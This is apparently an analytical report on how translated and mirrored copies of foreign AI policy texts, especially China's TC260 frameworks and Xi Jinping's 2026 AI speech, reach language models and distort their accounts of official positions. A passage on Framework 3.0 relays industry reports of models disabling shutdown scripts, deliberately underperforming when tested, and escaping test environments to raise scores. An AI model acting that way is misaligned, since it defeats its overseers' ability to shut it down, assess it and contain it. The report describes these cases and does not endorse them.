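# Machine-Translated and Mirrored Policy Texts, and What Language Models Say About Other Countries' Views on AI

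## How a foreign policy text on AI reaches a language model

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, what text comes next. It acquires this ability, and most of what it can state about the world, from its training corpus, the text its developers train it on. Its answer to a question about what the Chinese or Brazilian government thinks of the risks of artificial intelligence therefore depends on which documents about that government the corpus contains, and on any web pages the model looks up at the time. Some of those documents are originals, such as speeches, laws and statements on official sites, and others are copies. News aggregators republish official texts, often in machine translation, which is translation by software with no human translator responsible for the result. Propaganda networks do the same, as do content farms, which publish large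 amounts of cheaply produced or copied text to attract search traffic or advertising.

These copies may distort what a model says about a country's official position, meaning what its government has stated in a dated document or speech, which may differ from the views of the country's experts, companies and public. Officials and analysts use a model to look up foreign positions largely because they cannot read the originals, so they are unlikely to notice a mistake. A negotiator who reads in a model's answer that a foreign ministry rejects any limit on AI training may never propose a limit that the ministry had already endorsed. If the model instead presents a hedged remark as a firm commitment, the negotiator may base a proposal on support that does not exist.

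Little research deals specifically with AI policy texts. The studies in this section measured web text of all kinds or state media on territorial disputes, so applying their findings to statements about AI risk requires inference.

### Publication, translation and copying

Suppose a technology ministry posts a statement in Chinese on its website. The ministry, the statement and the copies that follow are invented. One sentence, carefully translated into English, reads, "Developers should in principle pause training of systems that people cannot control." The ministry also calls for more attention to *anquan*, a word that means both "safety" and "security".

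The ministry may publish its own English version, or a shortened one some weeks later, or none. *WWW State of Multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, puts the share of websites with more than one language version at 15%, and at 33.7% among the million most visited. Without an official translation, the first English text comes from someone else. Here an aggregator's software translates the page within minutes, drops "in principle" and writes "security" for *anquan* every time. Three more sites repost the aggregator's English, and one of them cuts the line that names the ministry. These reposts are mirrors, pages that republish a text from elsewhere, whether or not they translate it or name the source.

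The quality of machine translation depends a good deal on the language. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, then compared the results with the originals. Quality correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, a regularly updated public archive of web pages that developers use to build many training corpora. Models are therefore likely to translate a German statement better than a Khmer one, although newer models have narrowed the gap. The benchmark measures general translation quality, so a high score does not guarantee that a model will translate a term like *anquan* well.

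Translation also runs in the opposite direction, sometimes deliberately, from English text *about* a country into other languages. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes how a European academic consortium machine-translated two large samples of English web text, of 28 billion and 100 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that models process), into 36 languages. The consortium published the translations, about 1 trillion and 2.3 trillion tokens, as extra training material for languages with less text of their own. The 36 languages are nearly all European and include neither Chinese nor Russian. If an American news report on the imagined ministry were in one of those samples, a model could learn the ministry's views in Ukrainian or Turkish from an American paraphrase. Oepen and colleagues call for closer study of the pitfalls of training on such text.

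### From the web to the corpus

A crawler is a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Common Crawl released an archive of 2.16 billion pages for October 2026 alone. It lists Google's C4 and Hugging Face's FineWeb among the corpora that others have built from its crawls.

Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, a small text file on the site. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports such a file on 55.6% of the million most visited sites, though a given file may forbid a great deal or nothing. Which sites opt out affects the political text that crawlers collect. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from the FineWeb corpora. They define state media as any outlet that a government owns, operates or heavily influences, including independent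 public broadcasters such as the BBC. In the English crawls, outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the steep final rise, from about 60% in 2024, to publishers blocking crawlers, as pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while pages from controlled ones changed far less. These figures apply 2025 labels of control to every year, but with 2022 labels the share still rises from 33% to 82%. State media of both sorts made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025, so the shift is within a small category. Still, it makes a crawl more likely to include a state news agency's version of the imagined statement and lack a public broadcaster's report on it.

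The archive also leans heavily towards English, as Common Crawl acknowledges. The table gives the percentage of pages in each language from two sources. The second source includes the Russian figure missing from the first, but does not name the crawl it comes from, so the two columns cannot be combined into one ranking.

| Language | March 2026 crawl (Burkert and colleagues) | Unnamed crawl (*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026)) |
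|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06 | 42.1 |
| Russian | no figure | 6.5 |
| German | 5.98 | 5.7 |
| Japanese | 5.72 | 5.6 |
| Chinese | 4.99 | 5.6 |
| Spanish | 4.66 | 4.4 |
| French | 4.61 | 4.4 |
| Arabic | 0.65 | 0.7 |

Chinese speakers make up 14.3% of the world's population by the second source's count, well over twice their language's share of pages. The page figures rest on automatic labels from CLD2, which can identify 160 languages, according to Common Crawl. Burkert and colleagues think it probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts. In the smallest languages, a few publishers can supply a large share of the pages. Li and colleagues found that state media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual corpus, compared with 1.0% of the Russian pages and 0.2% of the Chinese pages.

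Developers process a crawl before using it, and the steps are easiest to follow in HPLT 3.0, because the consortium publishes its software along with its data. The companies behind the leading commercial models disclose much less. Oepen and colleagues began with 7.2 petabytes of archived web pages from 57 Common Crawl snapshots, dated 2014 to 2025, and older crawls by the Internet Archive.

The first step is text extraction, in which a program named Trafilatura tries to keep the main text of each page and discard menus, advertisements and other surrounding material. It often makes mistakes where the main text begins or ends. Fluent readers who inspected samples of the finished corpus found leftovers or damage, such as stray navigation text or truncated passages, in an estimated 29–43% of English documents but at most 5% of Chinese ones. In a ministry statement, the line most at risk is probably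 a short one at the top or bottom of the page, where a mirror tends to put "Source: Ministry of Technology".

A second program then labels each document's language. The inspectors put its error rate at 2% or less for Chinese, Russian and English, but it is less reliable at telling closely related languages apart. Between 66% and 75% of the documents labeled Bosnian were in another language, mostly Serbian, so a Serbian government text may be filed under the wrong country.

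Near-duplicate removal finds documents with largely the same wording and keeps one or a few of them. HPLT 3.0 uses a standard method, MinHash. The software cuts each document into short overlapping word sequences. If *A* and *B* are the sets of sequences in two documents, their similarity is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of sequences that occur in both divided by the number that occur in either. Nobody can compute this for every pair among billions of documents, so MinHash condenses each set into a short list of numbers, constructed so that the proportion of matching numbers in two lists estimates J. The aggregator's page and its three mirrors score close to 1 and collapse into a single document. A rival aggregator's translation does not join them. Set the sentence "developers should in principle pause training of systems that people cannot control" beside "in principle developers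 ought to suspend the training of uncontrollable systems". They have no three-word sequence in common, J is zero, and both stay in the corpus. So does the Chinese original, which shares no wording with either.

Repeated captures of the same page are a larger source of duplicates. To save computing time, Oepen and colleagues removed near-duplicates across the whole collection for every language except English, Russian and Chinese, where they did so only within each crawl. An English page captured by ten successive crawls can therefore enter the corpus ten times. Much of the material on Chinese and Russian policy is in these three languages.

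The text is then filtered for quality. HPLT's scoring tool rates documents on features such as length, odd characters and consistency of language, and sorts them into levels from 5 to 10. Such filters have a lot to remove. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) reports 76,404 polluted entries, mostly complete phrases from pornography and gambling spam, in a 150,000-entry vocabulary that software derived from a Chinese Common Crawl snapshot. To test the scores, Oepen and colleagues trained three small Spanish models, one on the lowest levels, one on the highest and one on a random sample. The model trained on the lowest levels did clearly worse than the others, but the one trained on the highest showed no clear gain over the one trained on the random sample. The scored features all concern form, so a fluent sentence that leaves out "in principle" scores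 as well as one that keeps it.

Some clumsy machine translation also gets through. The inspectors marked 2–8% of Chinese documents and at most 5% of English ones as "unnatural", which covers very obvious machine translation as well as keyword lists and boilerplate. The label is subjective (one Czech reader applied it to 34% of documents, another to 1%) and by design excludes translation that reads smoothly, so it cannot show how much of the web is machine-translated.

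What remains is a corpus of about 30 trillion tokens, 55% of them English.

### Training and retrieval

A copy can affect an answer by two routes. The first is pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict each next piece of text in a corpus of this kind. Every document slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. A thousand-token statement would make up one thirty-billionth of HPLT 3.0, which is negligible for the model's general behaviour. But on a narrow question, such as what one ministry wrote about pausing AI training, the corpus may contain only a few relevant documents, so a handful of copies could plausibly matter. The model keeps no record of which document it learned something from. An error it has absorbed stays until the developer trains the model further or replaces it.

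The second route is retrieval, in which the system looks up web pages when someone asks a question and answers from them. None of HPLT's steps applies here. A page can shape an answer within hours of going online, and the search may return only one page. However, the system can link to its source, and a reader who follows the link has some chance of catching the error.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of retrieval directly, though on territorial disputes rather than AI. They gave four models 720 questions about which country 251 disputed territories belong to, along with the state media articles closest in meaning to each question. Answers moved towards the claims of the country whose media the model was given, most strongly when the articles were in English, which governments direct at foreigners. When Li and colleagues pooled the media of all the claimants, answers became more consistent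 across languages but agreed least with Wikipedia, the measure of accuracy. Across all 16 combinations of model and source, state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in eight, raised it in two and left it about level in six. The four models, which include GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, are now old, and Li and colleagues left a repeat with newer ones to later work. A ministry's view of AI risk is also a different sort of question from the ownership of Crimea, since the ministry is the authority on its own view. The experiment does establish that giving a model a government's media can move its answer to a political question towards that government's position.

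### Three kinds of distortion

A copy has wrong content when it mistranslates a term or drops a clause. The lost "in principle" is one example. Another is translating *anquan* as "security", which can turn a remark about accidents into one about national defence. Wrong content is the only one of the three that a reader can find by comparing the copy with the original.

Wrong weight means that one text counts many times, even if each copy is accurate. A much-copied press release can outweigh the law that later replaced it. Li and colleagues extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, whose builders removed duplicates only within each crawl, as HPLT's did for English. Removing duplicates across the whole of FineWeb would leave 58 million, so the average article appears about twice. HPLT's history shows how much the scope of duplicate removal matters. In version 2.0, which removed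 duplicates only within each crawl or collection, Wikipedia supplied at least a quarter of the documents in more than 20 languages. In version 3.0, it did so in seven.

Without attribution, a government's claim reads as neutral fact. Li and colleagues used software to extract self-contained factual statements from Russian and Ukrainian state media. One from the Russian side was "the Crimea peninsula rejoined Russia", and one from the Ukrainian side was "Russia annexed Ukraine's Crimea peninsula". Neither shows whose account it is, so a model trained on either one has only the surrounding text to indicate the source. The imagined statement lost its source in the same way when the mirror cut the ministry's name. "Developers should pause training of systems that people cannot control" now reads like general expert advice, and a model that learned it from that page could repeat it without connecting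 it to the ministry.

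## Establishing what a government has said about AI risk

To check whether a model misreports a government's view of AI, a researcher needs an answer key, which is a dated and sourced list of what that government has said about AI. China is the main example below because its documents raise nearly all the difficulties involved.

The sources in this section are about AI policy, unlike most of those in the previous section. They show what governments published and how people translated and interpreted it. None measures whether copied or translated text has changed what a model says about a country's position.

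### Choosing questions and documents

"Has a Chinese government body named loss of human control over AI as a risk?" is a better test question than "What does China think about AI risk?", to which almost any answer is defensible. A dated document can settle the first question, and two people marking the same answer should agree.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a good precedent for choosing documents. It compared 44 American and Chinese documents, which researchers fluent in both languages read in the original. Its government texts were all national-level and mostly from 2023 or later, and it excluded think-tank reports, court decisions and international declarations. The researchers labelled each relevant passage by type of risk and flagged uncertain cases for the whole team to review. Two authors then independently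 graded the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak, and discussed their disagreements. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The team did not calculate how often its coders agreed, so the grades rest on its judgement. The 44 documents also include company white papers and model release papers, so the overlap is not purely between governments.

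An answer key on official positions would have to change parts of this design. It would list company papers separately. It would also restore international declarations, since a government that signs one has stated a position, even if it was addressing foreigners. Each entry would need an end date, so that a marker could tell an outdated answer from one learned from a bad translation. For example, Siddiqui and colleagues finished their analysis in June 2024, and the US government has since rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, one of their main American sources. A model that still describes the order as current policy is out of date.

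### Finding the original

On September 14, 2026, China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards committee, published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a guide to AI risks and countermeasures. Copies of the announcement spread much like those of the imagined ministry's statement. That evening, the state news agency Xinhua posted a three-paragraph notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released", 2026), and credited the WeChat account of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. At 13:41 the next day, the Beijing news site Qianlong (2026) ran the same three paragraphs under the same headline and credited a newspaper, *Beijing News*. Thirteen minutes later, the portal Sina (2026) reposted the notice and credited Qianlong.

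Qianlong's copy of the notice has no mistranslations or missing clauses, but the notice itself contains little information. It describes updated risk categories and countermeasures and the aim of keeping AI "safe and controllable", but doesn't mention catastrophic risk or AI escaping human control. A longer state media report, CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), focuses on grading risks and matching measures to them, and also omits both subjects. A model that had learned about the framework only from these pages could describe it without error and still miss its most striking passages.

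Those passages are in the original, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the CAC hosts on its website with an official English translation after the Chinese text. In the preface, the committee writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models and algorithms improve themselves recursively. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this development will exceed what people can foresee and control. The principles that follow include actively studying shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, taking timely measures against risks to human survival, and keeping AI under human control at all times.

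A text box gives examples. Some models that were told to shut down altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. Others broke out of a test environment and into real external systems to raise their scores. TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports, so an answer key should record that the committee relayed them rather than that the Chinese government found them.

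Some of this was already in version 2.0. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment article on that version, reports a call for people to keep the final decision at critical stages of AI systems and a suggestion of "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. The warning about self-improvement and the reported incidents go further than the passages it quotes. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), sees the main change as the attention to agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and to embodied AI such as robots. The original supports this view, with separate lists of risks for agents, including stolen credentials and corrupted memory, and for embodied AI, including physical injury by robots. It also has an appendix on managing agents.

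An answer key that recorded only the alarming passages would also mislead. The paragraph that mentions catastrophic risk also makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), and none of the framework's five principles calls for slowing AI development.

### Recording who said it and with what force

Each entry also needs an issuing body and a legal status. Xinhua's notice names TC260 as the publisher, working under the CAC's guidance. China Daily's English introduction to the interview with Wen attributes the framework to "the Chinese government". That is defensible, since the CAC is a government regulator, but it makes a committee's guide sound like a cabinet decision. The answer key should use Xinhua's narrower description.

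A document's legal force is easier to get wrong. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the first version, under the title *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, as "enacted" on September 1, 2024. TC260 released the *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) on September 9, and the law firm Haynes Boone's summary, *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, correctly calls it non-binding. "Enacted" may be the database's label for any finished document, but a reader or a model could easily take it to mean that the framework is law. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 are not binding either, though they may still lead to binding rules. Sheehan and Singer point out that four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards to carry it out, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect.

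Sometimes the final text can't be found publicly. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) listed two Chinese standards on data for generative AI that were final in April 2025, but in December it had still not found a public copy of either. An answer key can cite only the drafts of these standards and should label them as drafts.

Establishing what a government has said also requires separating its statements from those of experts, since the two are easily mixed. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo updated in October 2026 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, collects 13 items that suggest China is willing to coordinate on AI. Six come from Chinese leaders, a UN ambassador or the foreign ministry, including Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026. One is the passage on self-improvement from Framework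 3.0, and MIRI's English matches the Chinese closely. Another is the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which China signed along with other governments. The remaining five come from an AI safety institute and individual academics, and these contain the strongest language. Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. MIRI names the speaker each time, so the memo is accurate. A model that turned Zeng's words into "China warns of human extinction" would wrongly attribute an expert's view to the government.

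The same rule has to apply to experts who play down the risk. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the consultancy Concordia AI, a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that very advanced AI could escape control but ranks this as a medium-to-low priority because it thinks that is unlikely in the near term. This ranking does not count as an official position if Zeng's warning does not.

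Some sources fall between categories. ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations, covers a 2025 report on AI risk from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank. The report's four authors include people affiliated with the industry and public security ministries. It is still a research report, but an answer key should note these affiliations. An article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, is harder to classify. Published in November 2026, it warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports two views of the article. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie article, considers it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, while others may read it as the journal's own opinion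 and not a change in policy. The translation "intelligence explosion" is also open to argument, since some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发 as a looser "intelligence burst". An answer key can list the article under "Party journal" and mark its authority as disputed.

### Translating 安全

The hardest term to translate is 安全 (*anquan*) in the framework's title, which can mean "safety" or "security" and also appears in the imagined ministry's statement. CSET's translators had to choose between the two English words in a document on chatbots and similar services that TC260 had issued in February 2024. The original came with an English title that began "Basic security requirements", but CSET published its translation as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* and used "safety" in most of the text. The translators explained in a note that the document was mainly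 about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, and much less about preventing deliberate abuse or sabotage.

That decision is reasonable and openly explained, but the document's contents do not fit neatly under either "safety" or "security". An earlier version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), requires companies to stop using any source of training data in which more than 5% is "illegal and unhealthy information". It also requires them to keep a list of banned keywords and a bank of questions that the model must refuse to answer. A chatbot's criticism of the Communist Party is not an accident in the usual sense, and it does not involve an attack on the chatbot. As CSET noted in 2025, the Chinese standards on generative AI reflect the leadership's concern about content that the Party finds objectionable.

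TC260 has not been consistent in English either. Just over six months after the document with "security" in its title, it called its new framework the "AI Safety Governance Framework", and Framework 3.0 keeps that name. Haynes Boone, however, calls version 1.0 the "AI Security Governance Framework", and CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* uses the same name for version 2.0. The CADE page still has the words "ChatGPT said:" above its opening paragraph, which suggests that someone pasted in text from a language model. English-language pages therefore give the same series of documents two names, and a model might treat them as two different policies. Ding avoids the choice by writing "safety/security", and AI Safety in China similarly uses "safe/secure".

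Translating 安全 as "safety" throughout does not solve the problem, because its meaning changes within a single document. In Framework 3.0 it forms part of 国家安全 (national security), 网络安全 (cybersecurity) and 安全对齐 (training that makes a model follow safety rules). The official English table of contents lists a chapter titled "Inherent safety risks of AI". That chapter includes the risk that other countries will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, which few English readers would look for under "safety".

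An answer key should therefore keep the Chinese word, give the official English translation if there is one, and state separately which sense the context supports. For questions about losing control of AI, it can often rely on passages whose meaning doesn't depend on how 安全 is translated. Framework 3.0, for example, uses 失控, "loss of control", and states that AI must always remain under human control. Markers should accept either English title, but should mark an answer wrong if it draws a false conclusion from the word, such as that the 2024 requirements for chatbots are mainly about sabotage.

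### Do Chinese and Western concerns match?

The ambiguity of 安全 is part of a larger disagreement. In their article on Framework 2.0, Sheehan and Singer see growing official attention to the catastrophic risks that worry many Western AI safety researchers. They point to passages on loss of control and on terrorists using AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and to a proposal to keep such material out of training data. They conclude that the framework was mainly meant for a domestic audience rather than as diplomacy, although TC260 also published it in English. TC260 released it at a Chinese cybersecurity event, a week before a UN meeting that would have suited a diplomatic text better, and the previous version had already led to domestic standards. If they are right, the document is better evidence of what Chinese officials and their advisers actually think.

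China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, is more sceptical. In 2025 its researcher Alex Colville took issue with earlier work by the same two authors. Singer had cited a pledge on 人工智能安全 that major Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024, translated as "AI safety and security" in its English version. Singer saw in it a "strong similarity" between Chinese and international thinking about safeguards against catastrophic risk. Colville argues that the pledge must be read beside a set of government standards for generative AI, which 10 of its 17 signatories helped to draft. (Colville dates the standards to March 2025, CSET to April.)

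The standards require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions, which they must update every month. They list 31 main risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values" such as undermining national unity. One set of sample questions treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. A company must register its model with the CAC and meet the regulator's standards before it can legally launch the model in China. Colville concludes that the companies' promise of "safety" probably refers primarily to political security.

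The evidence for political priorities is strong, and Sheehan and Singer accept much of it. They write that control of politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules, and they do not expect that to change. But a company can test a model both for forbidden opinions and for resistance to being shut down, so the standards cannot show that the signatories care little about shutdown resistance. Framework 3.0, published a year after Colville wrote, also has passages on self-improving AI and disabled shutdown scripts that have no obvious connection with censorship. These passages make it hard to maintain that 安全 means only political control, though Colville does not claim that it does. However, the framework is guidance, while a company has to satisfy the regulator before launching a model. The two sides disagree mainly about how much weight the government gives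 to catastrophic risk, and a list of published statements cannot settle that.

Press reports from autumn 2026 give different impressions of how the Chinese government views AI risk. In September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) described Chinese policymakers as already preparing for some of the dangers that researchers at the American company Anthropic had warned about. Two weeks later, Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, wrote that Beijing had dismissed some AI warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. Both may be accurate, since a government can fear losing control of AI and still distrust foreigners who ask it to slow down.

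An answer key can handle the dispute by breaking the broad question into smaller ones and giving each its own status.

| Question | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Has an official Chinese body named loss of human control over AI as a risk? | Yes, TC260 in September 2025 and September 2026, in non-binding guidance | Settled |
| Do the principles of Framework 3.0 call for slowing AI development? | No, they make innovation the first priority | Settled |
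| Has political content been the main concern of China's binding AI rules? | Yes, according to both Sheehan and Singer and China Media Project | Settled |
| Did the companies' 2024 pledge refer to the risks that Western safety researchers mean? | Largely yes (Singer); mainly political security (China Media Project) | Disputed |
| How much weight does the government give to catastrophic risk? | A growing amount (Sheehan and Singer); political control comes first (China Media Project) | Disputed |

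On a disputed question, an answer earns full marks if it describes both readings and identifies who holds each. It loses marks if it presents either one as fact. This rule would reward a model that replied "experts disagree" to everything, so a test also needs plenty of settled questions, on which that reply is wrong. An entry's status can also change. If TC260 made its passages on loss of control a compulsory standard, for example, the last row would need new evidence and perhaps a new status.

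### Other countries and other languages

Similar methods work on a larger scale. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers rules for AI models that can perform many different tasks. Its sample is the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions, including Brazil, Kenya and Japan, that matter as markets or regulators but have no developer of the most advanced models. China and the United States are not included. The researchers accepted no summaries or news reports as sources. Their database gives each provision word for word, in the original language and in English, with its legal status, and outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

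Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, so a model that describes a rule correctly can easily be wrong about whether it is binding. For example, bills in Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria would require AI providers to assess the risks of their systems, but none of the four had passed when data collection ended on July 30, 2026. An answer that described any of these requirements as a legal duty would misstate the country's position.

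If Schwab and colleagues completed a search of a country's official sources and found no provision on a subject, they entered a "confirmed absence". If they could not complete the search, they entered "coverage uncertain". South Africa had no provisions within the scope of the study, and the government had withdrawn the only candidate, a draft national AI policy, in April 2026. An answer key needs to record such absences, because a model may well have learned from copies of a withdrawn draft. The study covered only certain types of rule, so the absence does not mean that South Africa has said nothing about AI.

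Nobody on the team read Arabic, German, Hebrew or Korean well enough, so they used AI-assisted translation, checked it by translating the English back into the original language, and asked experts to resolve any differences. This catches many mistakes but would probably miss one like "security" for 安全, because "safety" and "security" both translate back into 安全 and no difference appears. Serbian *bezbednost* also covers both meanings, and the Serbian service of CRI, the Chinese state broadcaster, used it in the headline of its report on Framework 3.0, *Kina predstavila Okvir za upravljanje bezbednošću veštačke inteligencije 3.0* (2026). The headline preserves the ambiguity of the Chinese title, so anyone who translates it into English has to choose between "safety" and "security" again, perhaps without knowing that TC260 chose "safety".

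PolicyCast provides the best available figures on how often someone compiling an answer key would have to rely on machine translation. It is a dataset of AI policies for testing predictions about which measures will pass and whom they will affect. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) lists in an appendix the English text that the dataset's creators had for each policy document in another language. Here, a published translation means one by the government or a human translator.

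| Original language | Documents | Published translation | Machine translation | Method not recorded | No English text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 23 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 10 |
| Spanish | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 other languages | 30 | 2 | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 71 | 4 | 53 | 2 | 12 |

The paper's main text reports 62 non-English policies out of 1,260, but its appendix reports 71 in a subset of 1,233, which cannot have more than the full set. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but in the appendix machine translations outnumber published ones by about thirteen to one. The table covers only one team's collection, so some of the machine-translated documents may have published translations that the team did not find. It also omits Chinese policies that the team obtained in English, because the team counted them as English documents.

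Le and colleagues did not formally check the quality of the machine translations, but they stored them separately from the official texts and did not use them for the labels that their researchers assigned by hand. Anyone compiling an answer key should be at least as careful, and should not work from English alone. Ten of the 23 Chinese documents in the table had no English text.

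## Comparing the versions of one speech

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, his first in-person appearance there (Vaid, 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026) describes the address as his most in-depth discussion of AI to date. An answer key on China needs an entry for the speech, but anyone writing that entry from English web pages will find several versions that differ on risk.

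Comparing the versions with the Chinese original shows what translators and editors changed. This evidence concerns AI policy, but it covers only what the pages contain, not their effect on any model.

### The five versions

The most convenient base for comparison is *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), a page from the foreign affairs office of Yunnan province that gives the Chinese original with the official English under each paragraph. Xinhua published the official English separately at 17:40 on the day of the speech, as *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026).

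An hour and a half earlier, at 16:09, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had posted a shorter English account, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). It follows the order of the speech and takes most of its sentences unchanged from the official translation.

The trading platform Webull (2026) carries another English account of the speech, credited to Zhitongcaijing, a Chinese financial news service. The page lists no translator, but the text reads like machine translation. Where the ministry writes that the tide on the Huangpu River "signaled a new chapter", Webull has "the tide is inspiring Xinlan". The software probably mistook 新澜 ("new waves") for a name.

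The fifth version, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), comes from Sinocism, a newsletter about China. Sinocism says it edited a translation by Claude, Anthropic's language model, so a named publisher is responsible for the final text.

### The passages on risk

The table follows the order of the speech. "Same" means that the ministry's summary uses the wording of the official full text.

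| Chinese original, with a literal translation | Official full text | Ministry's summary | Webull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 安全如何保障 (how to guarantee safety/security) | "How to ensure security" | Same | "how can security be guaranteed" |
| 治理如何跟上 (how can governance keep up) | "through adaptive governance" | Same | "how can governance keep up" |
| 确保安全可控 (ensure safe/secure and controllable) | "ensure that AI is secure and controllable" | Same | "ensure safety and control" |
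| 可信工具 (trusted tool) | "a trusted tool for humanity" | Absent | Absent |
| 内生和衍生风险 (inherent and derived risks) | "inherent and secondary risks" | Same | "endogenous and derivative risks" |
| 推动构建 (promote the building of) laws and warning systems | "put in place" | Same | "promote the establishment of" |
| 安全底线 (safety/security bottom line) | "line of security" | Same | "safety bottom line" |
| 防范滥用恶用 (prevent abuse and malicious use) | "prevent abuses and malicious use" | Same | "prevent misuse" |
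| 始终处于人类控制之下 (always under human control) | "always under human control" | Same | "always under human control" |
| 发展和安全并重 (equal weight to development and safety/security) | "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" | Same | Absent |
| 安全、可靠、可控 (safe/secure, reliable, controllable) | "safe, secure and controllable" | Same | Absent |
| 防范失控 (prevent loss of control) | "forestall loss of control" | Absent | Absent |

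Differences between "safety" and "security" are the easiest to spot but mostly the least important, since 安全 means both. Sinocism's version has "how is safety to be guaranteed?" where the official text has "security", a choice Sheehan finds "mildly interesting". The official translation uses both words within this speech, and so does Webull's version. A researcher who counted every switch as a distortion would report many distortions but learn little about China's position.

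"Controllable" is ambiguous even when everyone translates it the same way. According to Sheehan, Chinese policy in the 2010s used the word for a vague idea of state control over AI technology. Explicit references to humans losing control appeared in the early 2020s, and officials now also apply the word to industrial systems.

In several rows, Webull's version is closer to the Chinese than the official translation is. Sheehan calls "safety bottom-line" the more direct rendering of 安全底线 and notes that "bottom-line thinking" is a core theme in Chinese discussions of national security, a connection that is lost in "line of security". The question about governance keeping up implies that governance might fall behind, whereas the official English presents "adaptive governance" as the means of meeting ethical challenges. A month later, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026),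 a press release from the state newspaper Global Times, included the question of how governance could "keep pace", which is closer to the original than the official translation is. The official "put in place" is also firmer than the Chinese, in which Xi calls for promoting the construction of laws and warning systems.

The official English changes the meaning most in the row on development and safety. In Chinese, Xi states that China gives the two equal weight, a standard formula in its AI policy. In English, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which drops the idea of equal weight. Even Sheehan mistranslates the Chinese here, as "equal emphasis on safety and security", though 发展 means "development". A model that learned the official English perfectly could still overstate how much Xi prioritized safety. The government published both wordings, so an answer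 key should record both and note that they differ.

Webull's version also contains plain errors unrelated to AI risk. In the official text, Xi urges people to "tend to the garden of civilizations", so that all can appreciate and share the beauty of each one. Webull has "the 100 gardens of civilizations that are beautiful, beautiful and common". The Chinese 百花园 means a garden of a hundred flowers, but the software applied the number to the gardens. It also turned "changes unseen in a century" into "100 years of changes". A reader would notice that something had gone wrong in both places.

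Two sentences that read smoothly are more likely to mislead. "Prevent misuse" merges abuse with malicious use, which Xi names separately. Xi also proposes that countries *should* jointly oppose stretching the idea of national security in AI, but Webull's version reads "We jointly oppose", as if countries already did.

### The missing warning

Near the end of the full speech, Xi quotes an old saying about adapting to circumstances and remarks on AI's "staggering speed". He then calls for constantly refining "measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese is more pointed because it links the two: the faster AI develops, the more promptly people must improve those measures.

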